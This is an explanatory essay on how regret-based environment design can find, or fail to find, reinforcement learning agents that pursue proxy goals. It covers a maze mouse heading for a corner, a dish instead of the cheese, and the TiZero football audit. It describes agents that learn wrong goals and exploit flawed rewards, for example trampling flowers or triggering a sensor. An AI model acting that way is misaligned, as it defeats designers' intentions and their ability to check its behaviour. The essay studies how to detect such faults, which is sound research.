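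They took the best agent from several runs of prioritized level replay with MaxMC and had it drive through randomly generated levels. From these they chose 2,500 levels, in ten equal groups by the agent's success rate, ranging from almost never solved to almost always solved. They then ran the agent on them all again and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate on that level.

In a solvable level with one all-or-nothing reward, regret is roughly one minus the agent's success rate. A good estimate should therefore fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. It had no correlation with learnability, which peaks at intermediate success rates. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often got high scores. As a result, much of the agent's training took place in levels where it had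 little left to learn.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate critic caused the noisy, weak correlation they found. A robot that can't see most of the map can't forecast well whether it will reach the goal, and both scores depend on that forecast. Their explanation fits the calculation for the mouse, where positive value loss equals learnability if the critic is accurate.

A poor critic could also explain why MaxMC rises with success. If the critic can't tell levels apart and makes roughly the same forecast in all of them, differences in MaxMC come only from the agent's best recorded return in each level. The score would then partly measure whether the agent has ever succeeded in a level, which is more likely where it succeeds often. With ten attempts per level, the agent would have succeeded at least once in about 40% of the levels where its success rate is 5%, but in nearly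 all of the levels where its success rate is 50%.

To check whether regret itself was at fault, Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent only on solvable levels, using 1 − p as the score. This agent did about as well as the best of their other methods on the hardest random levels and on a hand-designed set. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly, because an unsolvable level has a success rate of zero and so gets the highest score. Regret therefore worked well for choosing levels, but computing it this way required knowing beforehand which levels were solvable.

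Their remedy, *Sampling For Learnability*, periodically tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), and mixes them with random levels during training. The reasoning is that p is the chance of a rewarding experience to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product measures the expected gain. The method beat domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL in four environments, including JaxNav and a standard maze.

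Learnability is a sensible score for teaching skills, but by design it has the blind spot that the other scores have by accident. A maze where the corner mouse never touches the cheese has a learnability of zero, the same as an impossible maze or one that the mouse always solves. A maze where the mouse strays onto the cheese 2% of the time gets the same score as one where it succeeds 98% of the time.

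This blind spot may not matter much for training at first, since an agent learns little from a level where it never gets a reward. It matters more for a search meant to reveal what an agent does wrong, because the levels where the agent always fails are the clearest evidence. Even for training, exact regret gave the best results in the cheese worlds, because it keeps such levels in the store and gives the mouse more chances to find the reward by chance.

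Learnability also requires outcomes that are clearly successes or failures. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the variance of an agent's returns could replace learnability where outcomes aren't so clear. Using variance wouldn't help in keys and chests if the mouse wasted about the same amount of time in every run, because its returns would hardly vary.

Their study concerned only skill, and none of their environments had a built-in proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. They thought learnability might help to the extent that it led to training on distinguishing levels.

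### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed several replacements for the older scores. Each uses a different signal, which changes how it would treat the corner mouse.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a second kind of prediction error to positive value loss. They train a model to predict what the agent will observe after each action, and they score a level by

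estimated regret = positive value loss + α × average prediction error

where α is an adjustable weight, unrelated to the share of distinguishing levels. They also favour levels where training appears to make other levels easier, a property they call *co-learnability*. In standard mazes, their method solved 22% more of the unseen test levels than ACCEL after the same number of training updates.

The extra term is unlikely to reveal a proxy goal. It measures the model's error in predicting the consequences of actions, and the consequences of walking to the corner are easy to predict. Cho and colleagues derive the term by splitting regret into parts, including the difference between the best policy's future rewards and the agent's. They show that the prediction error bounds the portion of this difference that comes from mispredicted consequences. The corner mouse's loss is in the remaining portion,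 because its model of the maze can be perfect while it walks away from the cheese. A clumsy mouse that keeps reaching unfamiliar places would probably have a higher prediction error.

Mead and colleagues make criticisms similar to those above. They point out that positive value loss gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, while agents tend to do worse than expected on difficult levels, and that MaxMC needs at least one run with a high return. Their replacement, *maximised negative advantage*, measures how far the agent falls short of expectations. At each point along the agent's path, it adds the rewards collected so far to the critic's forecast of future rewards. The highest total is an estimate of what the agent could have achieved, and the score is how far the agent then fell short of it, averaged over different starting points and time spans.

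The optimistic critic predicted 0.9 for the corner mouse, which got nothing, so the raw score is about 0.9. But Mead and colleagues multiply this score by zero if the agent has never solved the level. They added this rule because an overly optimistic critic would otherwise give high scores to impossible levels. The rule also gives a score of zero to every level where the mouse has always ignored the cheese.

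After one lucky run, the rule no longer applies, and the maze can get a high score for as long as the critic overestimates the agent's return. Once the critic becomes accurate, the score can't register losses that the critic has learned to predict, and its advantage over the older scores disappears. In the simplified case, measured over whole episodes, the average shortfall is again p(1 − p), because the critic forecasts p and the agent falls short by p in each failed attempt, which happens with probability 1 − p.

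Mead and colleagues combined their score with *dynamic environment generation*, in which the teacher builds each part of a maze just before the agent sees it. The teacher receives a small reward for each part, so it learns more easily which choices made the maze difficult. The method relies on the agent's limited view, so it wouldn't help in the cheese maze, where the mouse sees everything from the first step.

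Their hardest test, which is somewhat like the search for a rare distinguishing level, adds a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk straight to the goal, but in a small share it has to fetch the key first. Prioritized level replay did very badly with MaxMC or positive value loss and much better with the new score. Selecting by learnability also did badly. A better score can therefore bring out rare levels that require different behaviour. But the agent's goal is the same in both kinds of maze, and it lacks the ability to use the key, so the test provides little evidence about wrong goals.

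Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid estimating regret at all. They have the agent play a level, apply a trial update to its neural network, and measure how far the network's parameters θ move:

score = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

where α here is the size of the learning step. If the update follows the slope of the training objective, this quantity is approximately the improvement that the level brings. Yuan and colleagues call the derivation a motivation for the score and not an exact account of real training. Their agents did better than those from established methods in unseen mazes and in Craftax, a survival game.

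For the corner mouse, the trial update depends on the advantages. If the critic predicts a positive return, the shortfall moves the parameters, and the level gets a positive score even though the mouse has never succeeded there. This restores the signal that absolute value loss provided. If the critic already predicts zero return, the advantages are all zero, and the parameters barely change except through minor terms in the training objective. The level would therefore get a low score if the mouse consistently ignored the cheese and the critic had adjusted to that.

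Nobody appears to have tested these three methods on agents with a known proxy goal. Published results of that kind seem to exist only for max-latest and the exact calculation. The three grid worlds from those experiments would also suit a test of the newer scores. The exact solver shows which levels a good estimate should rank highest, and at least one plausible estimate has already failed in one of the worlds, keys and chests.

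## Which proxy goals can the level space or the reward hide?

Even an exact regret calculation can miss a proxy goal. Regret compares an agent's behaviour with the designer's reward, and only in levels the search can produce. An agent with the wrong goal therefore has low regret if none of those levels exposes the goal, or if the reward is wrong in the levels that do.

### Intended, rewarded and pursued goals

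The designer's goal, the behavior that earns reward, and the goal the trained agent pursues can all differ. In the cheese-world experiments, the mice were rewarded for getting the cheese, as intended, but some pursued something else.

A reward can also fail to match the designer's intentions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two reward functions. One represents the designer's preferences, and the agent optimizes the other, which only approximates the first. The model does not separately represent a goal that the agent picks up in training. Research on reward design often calls the written reward a "proxy reward", which is different from a proxy goal.

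The world with cheese on a dish shows how the two kinds of mismatch combine. Suppose the designer always wants the mouse to reach the cheese, the mouse is a skilled navigator, and the cheese and the dish are in different places.

| The reward pays for | The mouse pursues | Regret | Does the designer get what they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese | Low | Yes |
| Cheese | Dish | High | No |
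| Dish | Dish | Low | No |
| Dish | Cheese | High | Yes |

Regret is low whenever the mouse pursues the rewarded goal. It matches the designer's judgment only in the first two rows, where the reward is correct.

### Levels that never separate the goals

Suppose the search can change the walls and the mouse's starting square, but the cheese always stays in the top-left corner. A skilled mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese then has zero regret on every level, so neither a better regret estimator nor a longer search would reveal its goal. Langosco and colleagues describe the reward in such training levels as underspecified, so the learning algorithm's inductive bias determines which goal the agent learns.

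The search would still find high-regret mazes if the mouse navigated badly. Training on them would make the mouse better at reaching the corner.

The level space can also omit a parameter less obvious than the position of the cheese. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples, which earn a reward, and shields, which earn no reward but are useful while monsters are around. Agents trained in 25-step episodes learned to prefer shields even when no monsters were left. They rarely met that situation in training, because destroying all the monsters usually took more than 25 steps. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did meet it and learned the intended behaviour. A search that varied the map but kept episodes at 25 steps would have had little chance of exposing the problem.

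Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when the level generator never produces a distinguishing level. In their main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not produce one either, so when the generator produced none, the teacher had none to select or copy. They then tried three other kinds of edit, each making 12 small changes to a level. The kinds differed in whether those changes could affect the feature that separates the goals, which in the corner world is the position of the cheese.

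| What the edits do to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|
| Never move it (main experiments) | Very robust with exact regret at every positive share tested |
| Always reposition it, choosing a random square as often as the level generator does and the corner otherwise | Less robust |
| Give each of the 12 changes a one-in-twelve chance of repositioning it in that way | In between |
| Always move it to a random square | Distinguishing levels enter the store even at a share of zero |

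Edits that never moved the cheese worked better than some that did. If 1% of generated mazes have randomly placed cheese, the edits in the second row put the cheese back in the corner 99% of the time. The teacher may find a maze that exposes the mouse's proxy goal, but nearly all of its edited copies won't expose it. Edits that leave the cheese where it is produce copies that still expose the goal. The result therefore depends on how the search adjusts a feature, as well as on whether it can.

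Edits that always moved the cheese to a random square made training succeed even when the generator only put it in the corner. This shows that the level space matters a lot, but it is weaker evidence for the value of regret. ACCEL scored about one edited level for every newly generated one, so roughly half of the levels it considered had randomly placed cheese. In the corner world, domain randomization needed such levels to make up only about 10% of training, so an agent trained on ACCEL's mixture without any ranking by regret would probably have learned to find the cheese too. The researchers also had to know that the cheese's position was the feature to vary.

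### Proxy goals that survive a partial fix

A level space may expose a crude proxy but hide a subtler one. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the generator of distinguishing levels to placing cheese within a square region at the top left of the maze. They varied the size of the region and tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained by domain randomization did badly at every size. The regret-based methods increased the share of training mazes with cheese away from the exact corner, and in some cases their agents also learned to find cheese outside the region.

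That success goes beyond what the theory guarantees. Suppose the region is three squares wide, and a mouse goes to the cheese if the cheese is inside the region and to the corner otherwise. This mouse has zero regret in every training maze, but it ignores cheese elsewhere in the grid. The theorem on minimax regret doesn't rule out such a mouse, since the test mazes lie outside the level space.

Even when the level space includes levels with cheese in every position, a trained agent may still ignore the cheese in some places. To check for this, the researchers tested one agent from each training configuration in the corner world on 122 mazes that had the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. For each agent, they drew a map that coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

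Agents trained with more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, generally succeeded at more cheese positions. But some still had blind spots, where they did badly. When the generator could place cheese anywhere, the level space included these positions, so training could in principle have found the fault but failed to correct it. The maps cover only one agent per configuration and one arrangement of walls, so the exact locations of the blind spots mean little. The maps also record only returns, so they don't show whether a mouse that failed went to the corner or got lost.

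A tester can draw maps like these because the maze has few squares and the tester already suspects that the cheese's position matters. With hundreds of features to vary, a tester couldn't draw a map for every combination.

### Level spaces too large to search

Making everything in a level adjustable is the obvious remedy, but it can make the levels that reveal a proxy goal extremely rare. Suppose a proxy goal is visible only when 20 independent on-off settings each have a particular value. About one random level in a million would qualify. A run that draws 1.6 million random levels, as ACCEL did in the cheese worlds, would find one or two. With 30 such settings, only about one run in 700 would find any.

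Editing helps if each step towards the right combination of settings raises regret a little, because the search can then keep the higher-regret level and edit it further. If regret stays at zero until all the settings are right, edits are no better guided than random draws.

*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post written about three years after the method was introduced, notes that researchers had demonstrated it only in small parameter spaces. The post gives the example of a robot simulator that accepts any configuration file of a certain format. Searching all such files efficiently would require prior knowledge of which ones matter.

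The post recommends learning the level space from examples. Its method, Data-Regularised Environment Design (DRED), trains a generative model on a starting set of realistic levels and blends pairs of them to make new ones. In the post's example, an agent with a limited view looks for the exit of a cave. In realistic caves, plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. An unrestricted search might put lava near every exit because the agent finds those caves harder, and so teach it to associate exits with lava. DRED keeps the realistic pattern, and its agents did better on unseen test levels than agents trained with robust prioritized level replay or ACCEL.

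However, "go towards the plants" is a proxy for "find the exit". It is sensible when the agent can't see the exit, but a serious fault if the agent can see the exit and still walks towards the plants. To catch that fault, a search needs caves where the plants don't lead to the exit, and DRED makes such caves less likely. Similarly, if every example maze has its cheese in the corner, a good model of those examples will generate mazes with the cheese in the corner too. Someone has to decide which patterns the search may break, and a proxy goal nobody has thought of may depend on one of the patterns they keep.

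### Simulators learned from data

A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, so it can serve as a simulator when none exists. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained agents entirely inside a world model, using unsupervised environment design to select among the worlds the model generated. The agents transferred well to held-out environments, although the world model had learned from a narrower dataset. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model for testing instead of training. Given a candidate environment configuration, the model generates an episode, including the trained agent's likely actions, and predicts whether the agent would fail.

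These methods can widen the level space, but a world model may learn the same proxy as the agent. World models often predict rewards as well as observations. If the cheese is in the corner throughout the data, a model that predicts a reward for reaching the corner fits the data as well as one that predicts a reward for reaching the cheese. If the search then generates a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the corner mouse would have zero regret under the first model, and a mouse that went to the cheese would have high regret. A tester can check a predicted failure by running the agent in the real environment, but a failure the model does not predict is easy to miss.

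The search can also vary the task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that earlier methods searched over levels for one fixed task, while theirs also changes the instruction. An agent that always went to the same kind of place would fail under many of the instructions and have high regret. But the rewards for all these tasks come from a shared set of event detectors, such as one for being in front of a ball. A faulty detector would make the reward wrong in every task that used it.

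### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the designer can't directly detect whether the mouse has reached the cheese, so they put a sensor in the dish and reward the mouse for triggering it. This works as long as the cheese is on the dish. The search then produces a maze with the cheese 5 steps from the mouse and the dish 11 steps away, where reaching either ends the episode. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return under the written reward is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904.

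A mouse that goes to the cheese does what the designer wants, but its regret is 0.904 because it never triggers the sensor on the dish. A mouse that goes to the dish has zero regret. A regret-driven teacher would therefore store this maze and train the first mouse on it until it went to the dish. If the sensor had been on the cheese, the first mouse would have had zero regret and the second a regret of 0.961.

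The problem can arise even if the reward only leaves something out. Suppose the designer wants the mouse to fetch the cheese without trampling a flowerbed but rewards only the cheese. The path through the flowers takes 5 steps and the path around them takes 15. A mouse that goes through the flowers has zero regret, while one that goes around them has a regret of 0.092 because it arrives later. A reward that ignores the flowers therefore gives a higher return for trampling them whenever that saves time.

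A simple bound shows how much an error in the reward can matter. Suppose that, in a given level, the written reward and the intended one give every policy returns that differ by at most d. The best achievable returns then also differ by at most d, so

regret under the intended reward ≤ regret under the written reward + 2d

If d is small in every level, low regret is still reassuring. In the maze with the separate dish, d is 0.961, so the bound guarantees nothing. A reward that is accurate in 99.99% of levels may still have a large d in the rest. A search for high regret can find those levels just as it finds levels that expose a proxy goal, whereas domain randomization would rarely train on them.

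### What a written reward is evidence of

The theorem on minimax regret assumes that the reward correctly distinguishes levels. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example to give a general reason to doubt this assumption. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. When the robot encounters lava, her reward gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

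Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants and not as its definition. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × U)

Here U is the value, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

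If the training environment contains no lava, an intended reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it give the same value of U for any reward Alice might write. Her choice of reward therefore doesn't change their relative probabilities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the more everyday example of engineers designing a self-driving car's reward in clear weather.

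The argument applies to a search for proxy goals. If the cheese is on the dish in every maze the designer has considered, "reach the cheese" and "reach the dish" explain the reward they wrote equally well. Mazes where the cheese and the dish are apart can reveal a proxy goal, but the written reward may therefore be poor evidence of what the designer wants in those mazes.

This conclusion is too pessimistic for some rewards. A designer who writes a program to check the cheese's exact position was probably thinking of the cheese, not the dish. The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leaves out this clue because it uses only the behaviour that the reward produces, but one could add the clue to the prior probabilities. The argument is more convincing when the reward comes from a sensor in a dish or from a neural network trained on examples to recognize success.

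In the experiments, a robot planned for the worst case among the intended rewards it considered plausible. It reached lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when nothing in its input was labelled as lava. In another test, two sensors agreed during training but later disagreed about some squares, and the cautious robot went to a target that both recognized. The method worked less well when the written reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into known types. The robot then had to infer which simple reward on its raw inputs could explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and how uncertain that reward was.

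The researchers acknowledge that this caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the intended reward, and in these experiments every candidate was a simple weighted sum of features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future training methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish between goals, but they did not develop such a method.

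### Searching for mistakes in the reward

If the reward is uncertain, a search can look for levels that would help people clarify it. He and Dragan (2021) did this in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. Their algorithm keeps a set of rewards that the designer might have intended and looks for the environment that would best narrow the set. The designer sees how the car behaves there and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

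They tried the method with 14 robotics experts and counted faults such as collisions and driving off the road. Rewards designed with its help led to fewer faults in held-out environments than rewards designed with random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

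He and Dragan assume that the car can plan well for any reward it receives, so they attribute bad behaviour to the reward. A regret-driven search for proxy goals relies on the opposite assumption, that the reward is right and the agent is at fault. When a trained agent's behaviour conflicts with its reward in an unusual level, a person has to judge which of them is wrong. He and Dragan's method works best if the environments available during development include everything the car will meet later, so a restricted level space would limit their method too.

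*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that needs no written reward. It learns what an expert wants by observing the expert in environments the algorithm chooses. It picks the environment where the lowest average regret any policy can achieve is highest, with the average taken over possible rewards according to its current beliefs.

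Suppose the algorithm assigns equal probability to the cheese and the dish being the goal. In the maze with the dish 11 steps away, going to the cheese has an expected regret of 0.452 (half of 0.904), and going to the dish has an expected regret of 0.480 (half of 0.961). Even the better choice has an expected regret of 0.452, so this maze is a good one to show the expert. A maze with the cheese on the dish has an expected regret of zero, because the same path is best for either goal. A search based on regret can therefore find levels that separate two candidate goals without assuming which of them is right.

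Their own maze experiment had three goal squares and several strips of lava, all in unknown positions. After seeing an expert in three chosen mazes, the algorithm had located all the goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, and random mazes also failed to reveal all three. The results were less clear in continuous control tasks. In a continuous maze, the learned rewards led to 71% of expert performance in unseen test environments, compared with 53% with randomly chosen environments. For two of the three simulated robots, random choice did about as well.

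Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest score over all available environments is zero, optimising the average of the rewards still considered possible gives optimal behaviour in each of those environments. The guarantee covers only the environments in the set. If none of them separates the cheese from the dish, the score is zero even though the algorithm cannot determine which one the expert wants.

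### Asking for help after training

When no level available before deployment exposes the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right, then ran it in levels where the coin could be anywhere. A second agent, trained on those varied levels, served as the expert, supplying an action whenever the first agent asked.

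The first agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. It always did better with this help than without it, but it mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. The researchers then used an anomaly detector to decide when to ask. This worked better, but asking at random moments did as well as the detector and clearly better than asking when uncertain.

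To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The one given the game screen performed far better than the earlier methods, asking 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other was given only the first agent's internal representation of the screen. It also performed well, but it asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges.

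Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. The agent never needed to notice the coin in training, because running to the right was enough. It can therefore pursue its proxy goal confidently in the situations where it most needs help. The expert's help was also temporary, because the researchers did not retrain the agent on the expert's actions. The agent could run past the next coin unless it asked for help again at the right moment.

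## When an agent has several faults, which ones does the search bring up?

A real agent usually has several faults. For example, a mouse may walk to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, get trapped in certain layouts, and meet some mazes where it lacks the information to choose well. A regret-driven search keeps a limited number of levels, choosing those with the highest estimated regret whatever the cause, so levels that expose one fault can displace levels that expose another.

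### Which levels get a place in the store

In prioritized level replay, once the store is full, a new level gets a place only if its score is higher than the lowest score already there. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual rule for choosing which stored level to replay. The probability of replaying level θ is

P(θ) = (1 − τ) × R(θ) + τ × S(θ)

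R(θ) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. A smaller β concentrates replay on the top ranks. S(θ) grows with the time since the level's last replay, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between R(θ) and S(θ). S(θ) gives neglected levels another turn, but it can't select a level that was never stored.

An invented example shows how much the ranking matters. A search uses exact regret, with a discount factor of 0.99, to score 10,000 mazes for a mouse with two faults. In 100 of the mazes, the cheese is in the corner, 20 steps away, but a spiral near the start traps the mouse, so its regret is 0.826 in each. In three others, the cheese is outside the corner and the mouse ignores it. Its regret is zero in the rest. The table shows how often the search replays the three mazes that expose the proxy goal when β is 1 and τ is 0.

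| Distance to the cheese in the three mazes | Regret there | Share of replays, store of 50 levels | Share of replays, store of 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 steps | 0.818 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 19 steps | 0.835 | 41% | 31% |

The mouse behaves the same way in both rows, but moving the cheese two steps closer raises the three mazes from just below the spirals in the ranking to just above them. That change in ranking alone determines whether someone looking at the store would notice the proxy goal.

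Mitsides and colleagues had a similar problem in a working system, where a language model writes new levels for the survival game Craftax. Without an extra incentive, the agent collected the game's easy early rewards instead of pursuing a level's own goal. This wasn't a proxy goal in the strict sense, because the agent was responding to its reward as written. But the language model still couldn't distinguish whether the agent's success rate was low because the level was too hard or because the agent was ignoring the goal. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the main game.

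During training, the spirals usually hide the proxy goal only for a while. As the mouse learns to escape them, its regret on them falls and other levels can replace them. But a store of 50 did not keep the three rejected mazes, so the search has to find another like them, which takes about 3,300 draws on average. Until then, training on the spirals also rewards the mouse for going to the corner, because every spiral maze has its cheese there.

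The delay can become permanent if regret in the top-ranked levels can't fall, or if the agent has stopped learning.

### When the highest regret can't fall

Levels with irreducible regret, which comes from information the agent lacks, can keep other levels out of the store indefinitely. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, no policy can get its worst-case regret in the two T-mazes below 1, while regret in the ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximizes regret therefore settles on choosing each T-maze half the time and never chooses the ordinary mazes, the only ones where the agent can still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

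The algorithm that puts their series of minimax problems into practice is called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), and it uses several stores:

1. The algorithm fills a first store by robust prioritized level replay and trains the agent on it for a fixed number of steps.
2. It starts a new store and rejects any level that gives the agent exactly the same experience as a level in an earlier store.
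3. In the new levels, the agent learns only from the parts of an episode that it can distinguish from those earlier levels. This roughly preserves its earlier behaviour.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 for a small number of rounds, such as four.

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust prioritized level replay, giving both methods the exact regret. In one test, the agent had to pick the one correct lever out of 64, and the teacher decided whether the agent could see the answer. Rewards and penalties were ten times larger when the answer was hidden. Random guessing then had a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret couldn't exceed 2 when the answer was visible. Robust prioritized level replay trained the agent almost entirely with the answer hidden, and the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. The ReMiDi agent guessed equally badly when the answer was hidden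 but always chose correctly when it was visible.

In a test with simulated robots, some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. On ordinary walking, a four-legged robot scored −50 when trained with robust prioritized level replay and 257 when trained with ReMiDi, and three other robots showed the same pattern. Robust prioritized level replay did less damage in mazes where the teacher could blindfold the agent. It chose blindfolded levels almost exclusively, but its agent still solved many of the test mazes.

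The researchers designed all these tests to contain irreducible regret. They say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because current regret estimates are inaccurate, and they expect it to matter more as the estimates improve. Replacing regret with learnability wouldn't help in the T-mazes, because an agent that guesses at random there succeeds half the time. That success rate gives the highest possible learnability, even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

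None of the tests included a proxy goal, but we can infer how the search would handle one. If a mouse ignored the cheese in some of the ordinary mazes, a search that had settled on the T-mazes would never return those ordinary mazes. ReMiDi would reach them in its second round because they look different from the T-mazes.

ReMiDi can't address every proxy goal, though. If the mazes that expose the proxy give the agent the same views throughout as a level stored in an earlier round, ReMiDi rejects them in every later round. If the views match only at first, the agent has to keep its earlier behaviour until they differ, even if that behaviour leads it away from the cheese. Within each round, ReMiDi still puts the highest-scoring levels first, whatever caused their scores.

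### An audit of a finished football team

An agent that has finished training keeps all its faults, so training no longer removes some and leaves the search to find others. The main published audit of such an agent is *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024). Its method, MADRID, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, which plays full eleven-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. Ten copies of its network each control one outfield player, while the simulator controls the goalkeeper.

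A level here is a starting position for the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play lasts up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match, and stops if either team scores. To estimate regret, MADRID uses *reference policies*, which are other teams that take TiZero's place:

estimated regret = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B, where a result is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. The formula compares how a reference (π_R) does against TiZero (π_T) with how TiZero does against itself from the same position. The resulting estimate can't exceed the true regret except by chance, because the best possible team would do at least as well as the reference.

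The 51 reference policies were 48 checkpoints saved during TiZero's training and three bots that come with the simulator. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the field into 160 regions and grouped levels by the region the ball is in. Their archive has one cell for each combination of region and reference policy, 8,160 in total, and each cell can hold one level. The search picks a stored level, shifts the ball and players slightly at random, and estimates the new level's regret. It stores the new level if the matching cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

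A *quality-diversity* search looks for a high-scoring example of each type instead of the highest scores overall, which prevents one fault from filling the archive. In the invented maze example, an archive with one cell for each cheese position would put all 100 spirals in the same cell, because their cheese is in the corner. The three mazes that expose the proxy would get their own cells if their cheese was in different places.

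The benefit depends on which features define the cells. If the archive sorted mazes by the mouse's starting square, the spiral mazes could fill most of the cells and again exclude the mazes that reveal the proxy goal. Sorting by the ball's position separates attacking from defending, but levels that reveal different faults with the ball in the same region still displace each other.

TiZero did slightly better than the references on average from random starting positions. From the positions that MADRID found, the references scored against it about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal. In about 90% of the levels, a reference that is weaker overall did better than TiZero. A version of the search that kept the archive but drew every new position at random found less regret, because it didn't use earlier finds to choose new positions.

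Chance probably inflates some of these gaps, because each estimate averages only four repetitions and each cell keeps its highest estimate. Suppose that, from some position, TiZero and a reference each score in half their attempts and the other team never scores. The true gap is zero, but with four attempts each, the estimate would be 0.5 or more about one time in seven.

### Missing skills, proxy goals or neither

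Samvelyan and colleagues watched the levels with the highest regret and described eleven weaknesses, which they call tactical or strategic mistakes. The regret scores don't help sort these mistakes by cause. An own goal has a higher score than a blocked shot, but neither score shows what the player was trying to do.

TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives away a free kick. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that it lacks a deep understanding of the rules, which would be a skill deficit. A proxy goal such as "get the ball to the most advanced teammate" would also lead to these passes. That proxy would work well in most attacks, but random starting positions may leave teammates offside more often than normal play does.

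In other levels, TiZero's players shot at their own goal for no apparent reason. They may have lost track of which way they were attacking, which again would be a missing skill. Or they may have learned to shoot at whichever goal is near, which is usually the right one when a team is in a position to shoot. That proxy should produce own goals from many positions close to TiZero's own goal, whereas confusion would probably produce them more erratically.

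The players also sprint all the time. This makes it hard for them to stop an opponent who moves slowly with the ball, and they miss easy chances that the references take after slowing down. Samvelyan and colleagues list these as two weaknesses, but constant sprinting causes both. The game allows players to stop sprinting, as the references do, although TiZero may not know how to play well at a lower speed. The sprinting also isn't directed at any particular outcome. It is most simply described as a fixed habit, rather than a missing skill or a proxy goal.

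TiZero sometimes shot from a narrow angle and the goalkeeper blocked the ball, while a reference first moved to a better position. Both were trying to score, so this looks like poor judgement, a missing skill. In other levels, TiZero hesitated in front of goal until the goalkeeper or a defender took the ball. This hesitation was the weakness that the bots exposed most often, and it is evidence against a proxy goal of shooting as early as possible.

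The failure to pass is harder to classify. TiZero tended to keep the ball when a teammate had a better chance of scoring. Each player may be trying to score by itself instead of helping the team score, which would be a proxy goal. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that TiZero is just unfamiliar with effective passing. TiZero readily passes to offside players, which is weak evidence that it doesn't generally prefer to keep the ball.

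The clearest case is a player who ran endlessly up and down the same stretch of field with the ball. This behaviour has no visible aim, so it isn't goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires the behaviour to be goal-directed.

*Reward shaping* in TiZero's training may also explain several of these weaknesses. It adds rewards for intermediate steps that are supposed to help, while the audit's regret counts only goals. If one of the extra rewards encouraged a bad habit, the habit would show up as regret in the audit, even though TiZero was doing what it had been rewarded for in training.

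### References that share the fault

Like PAIRED's antagonist, a reference policy can reveal a fault only if it doesn't have the same fault. If TiZero learned a proxy goal early and kept it, most of the 48 checkpoints would have that goal too, so comparing TiZero with them would reveal no gap.

The failure to pass may be an example. Samvelyan and colleagues describe it by comparing the team with the three bots, all of which regularly pass to well-placed teammates. If the checkpoints pass as rarely as the finished team, an audit that compared the team only with checkpoints would have missed this weakness.

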